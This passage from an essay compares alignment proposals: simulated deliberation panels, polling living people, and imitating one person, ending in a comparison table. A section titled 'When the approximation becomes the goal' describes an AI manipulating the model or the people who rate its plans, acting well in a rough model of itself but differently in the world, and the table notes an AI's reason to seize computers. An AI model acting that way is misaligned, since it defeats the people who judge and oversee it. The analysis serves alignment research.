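2. People from varied backgrounds discuss these questions, with AI assistants to look up facts. Each participant also writes a page or two about the experiences and beliefs that shaped their views.
3. A language model trains on the recordings and learns to argue as each participant did, given that person's description.
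4. For a new question, copies of the model with different descriptions hold a debate, and the system combines their conclusions by compromise or by a vote.

The savings are large. Leike estimated that a dollar spent on GPT-3.5, a language model of the time, could pay for tens of hours of simulated discussion. He imagined a button beside each chatbot response that anyone could press to challenge it. This would start a simulated panel discussion that users could read or join. If the panel disagreed with the chatbot, the case could go to human reviewers.

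The design gives up most of what CEV was meant to achieve. The simulated citizens represent people as they are, so researchers have to record new discussions when people change their minds. Moral progress would therefore be no faster than it is among living people, which Leike considered a disadvantage. This limit may also make the design safer, since it would keep the AI from moving far ahead of real opinion in the wrong direction. Leike thought that making simulated people better at deliberating without changing their values was a major long-term challenge.

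He also listed more practical drawbacks. Models reproduce stereotypes and are poor at simulating how people change their minds, and nobody is responsible when a decision turns out badly. He thought the best test of a simulated panel was whether it reached the same decision as a real one. The six models in the South Korean nuclear test failed by this standard, but they had not been trained on recordings of real deliberation, so the result doesn't settle whether his proposal would work.

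An informal online trial, *democratic AI constitution round robin debate and synthesis*, used much less information than Leike proposed. It prompted a language model to represent whole groups, such as liberals and environmentalists, with a few sentences on what each group emphasizes. A debate between such characters might produce useful arguments, but each character stands for a group rather than a particular person, so no real person could check whether the model had represented their own views correctly.

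Leike meant simulated panels to be an approximation that would take few resources for the many small decisions, not a replacement for people in important ones. He thought researchers should keep checking a sample of the results with real participants.

### Asking the living

The AI could also ask real people instead of simulating them. In *Deliberative Technology for Alignment*, Konya, Turan and colleagues (2023) expect modern AI to improve the technology that governments, companies and charities already use to consult large numbers of people about decisions.

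If every living person gave an hour a year, panels of 1,000 people could answer about 16 million questions, with each person spending half an hour per question. That would be enough to ask about all of the roughly one million versions of the council's law, though it would be an absurd use of humanity's time. It would be far too few questions for an AI that compares trillions of possible futures. Such an AI would have to shortlist plans itself and ask people only about the few that mattered most.

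The answers would also reflect people's present opinions, including their mistakes. If Ruth rejected the ban because she wrongly feared for her flour deliveries, the AI could explain the exemption and ask again, but this corrects only simple errors of fact. To learn what she would think after fifty years of reflection, the AI would have to wait fifty years. This may not matter much for reversible decisions, since the AI can change course if Ruth later changes her mind.

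### Imitating one person

Wyeth proposes emulating a person without a brain scan, by training a network to imitate that one person. He advises against starting from a large existing language model. A network trained from scratch probably wouldn't begin much more intelligent than the person it imitates, so people would have a chance to notice if the training had gone wrong.

In a note added to his post, Wyeth says the biggest obstacle is keeping the rest of the world out of what the network has to predict. Suppose the network has to predict Ruth's next remark while a customer is talking to her. If the recordings don't include everything the customer says, the network has to predict the customer too, and it may learn to model much more than Ruth. The training would need a very carefully controlled environment, and Wyeth isn't sure how hard that would be to arrange.

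He concedes that imitation would also make the system less competitive. If an emulation needed 100 times as much computing as an ordinary AI to do the same work, the gap would be large but fixed. He thinks people might accept that because they would trust copies of themselves more. But he expects the gap to widen, because human brains aren't built to improve themselves quickly. Emulations could help somewhat by writing ordinary software tools that they understood. They could also run faster and do alignment research at perhaps 100 times human speed, but that helps only if more dangerous kinds of AI development stop in the meantime. Otherwise, the emulations would have to learn how to improve themselves safely while competing with systems that improved without such care.

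### When the approximation becomes the goal

Readers of Christiano's design worried that the AI might influence what the simulated people decide. Approximations that need less computing power can make this worse. If the goal is still the verdict Ruth would reach, a coarse model is only evidence about that verdict, and an AI that fooled the model would make its own estimate less accurate. But if the designers make the coarse model's answer the goal, the AI gains by finding whatever description of a plan gets a high rating from the model. A cruder model probably has more such weaknesses. A goal that consists of living people's answers has the same problem, because the AI can manipulate the people.

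Limited computing power also weakens a defence Christiano had in mind, in which the simulated people examine the AI before they choose its goal. With an unlimited computer they could simulate the AI exactly, but on a real machine they might have only a rough model of it. The AI could then behave well in that model but differently in the world.

### Which proposals the cost objection defeats

Limited computing power rules out any design in which the AI must finish a computation before it acts, if that computation needs Christiano's unlimited computer, exact solutions to Hibbard's equations or an emulation that follows every molecule. Neither Christiano nor Hibbard required the AI to finish first. Designs that rely on actual emulations of modest detail, including long reflection by one person, HCH with emulated copies and Wyeth's imitation, would have to wait, mainly for brain scans or recordings.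 That delay could be fatal if other AI arrives first.

Limited computing power doesn't rule out simulated deliberation or consulting living people, since neither needs an emulation. But both capture only people's present opinions, and the simulations don't yet predict even those well. Christiano's 2012 definition and QACI also remain possible if the AI only has to estimate the goals they define. However, the AI would then need to forecast the results of long reflection, and nobody can check such a forecast.

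| Design | Number of people | Length of thought | Needs an emulation? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano's 2012 definition | One, plus any companions she creates | Unlimited | Only in the definition | Nobody can check the AI's estimate |
| Hibbard's poll | Everyone, or a sample | One conversation each | No, if coarse models are accurate enough | All the models may make the same mistake |
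| HCH | One, in many copies | A day or so per copy | No, if a program can predict the answers | Long experience doesn't fit into short episodes |
| QACI | One, in many hypothetical weeks | A week at a time | No, but the definition covers whole universes | The AI has a reason to seize computers |
| Simulated deliberation | A panel with varied backgrounds | Hours of debate | No | Present models predict deliberation badly |
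| Asking living people | As many as will take part | As long as they can spare | No | Slow, and open to influence by the AI |
| Imitating one person | One | As long as the copy runs | Yes, a learned one | Falls behind less careful competitors |
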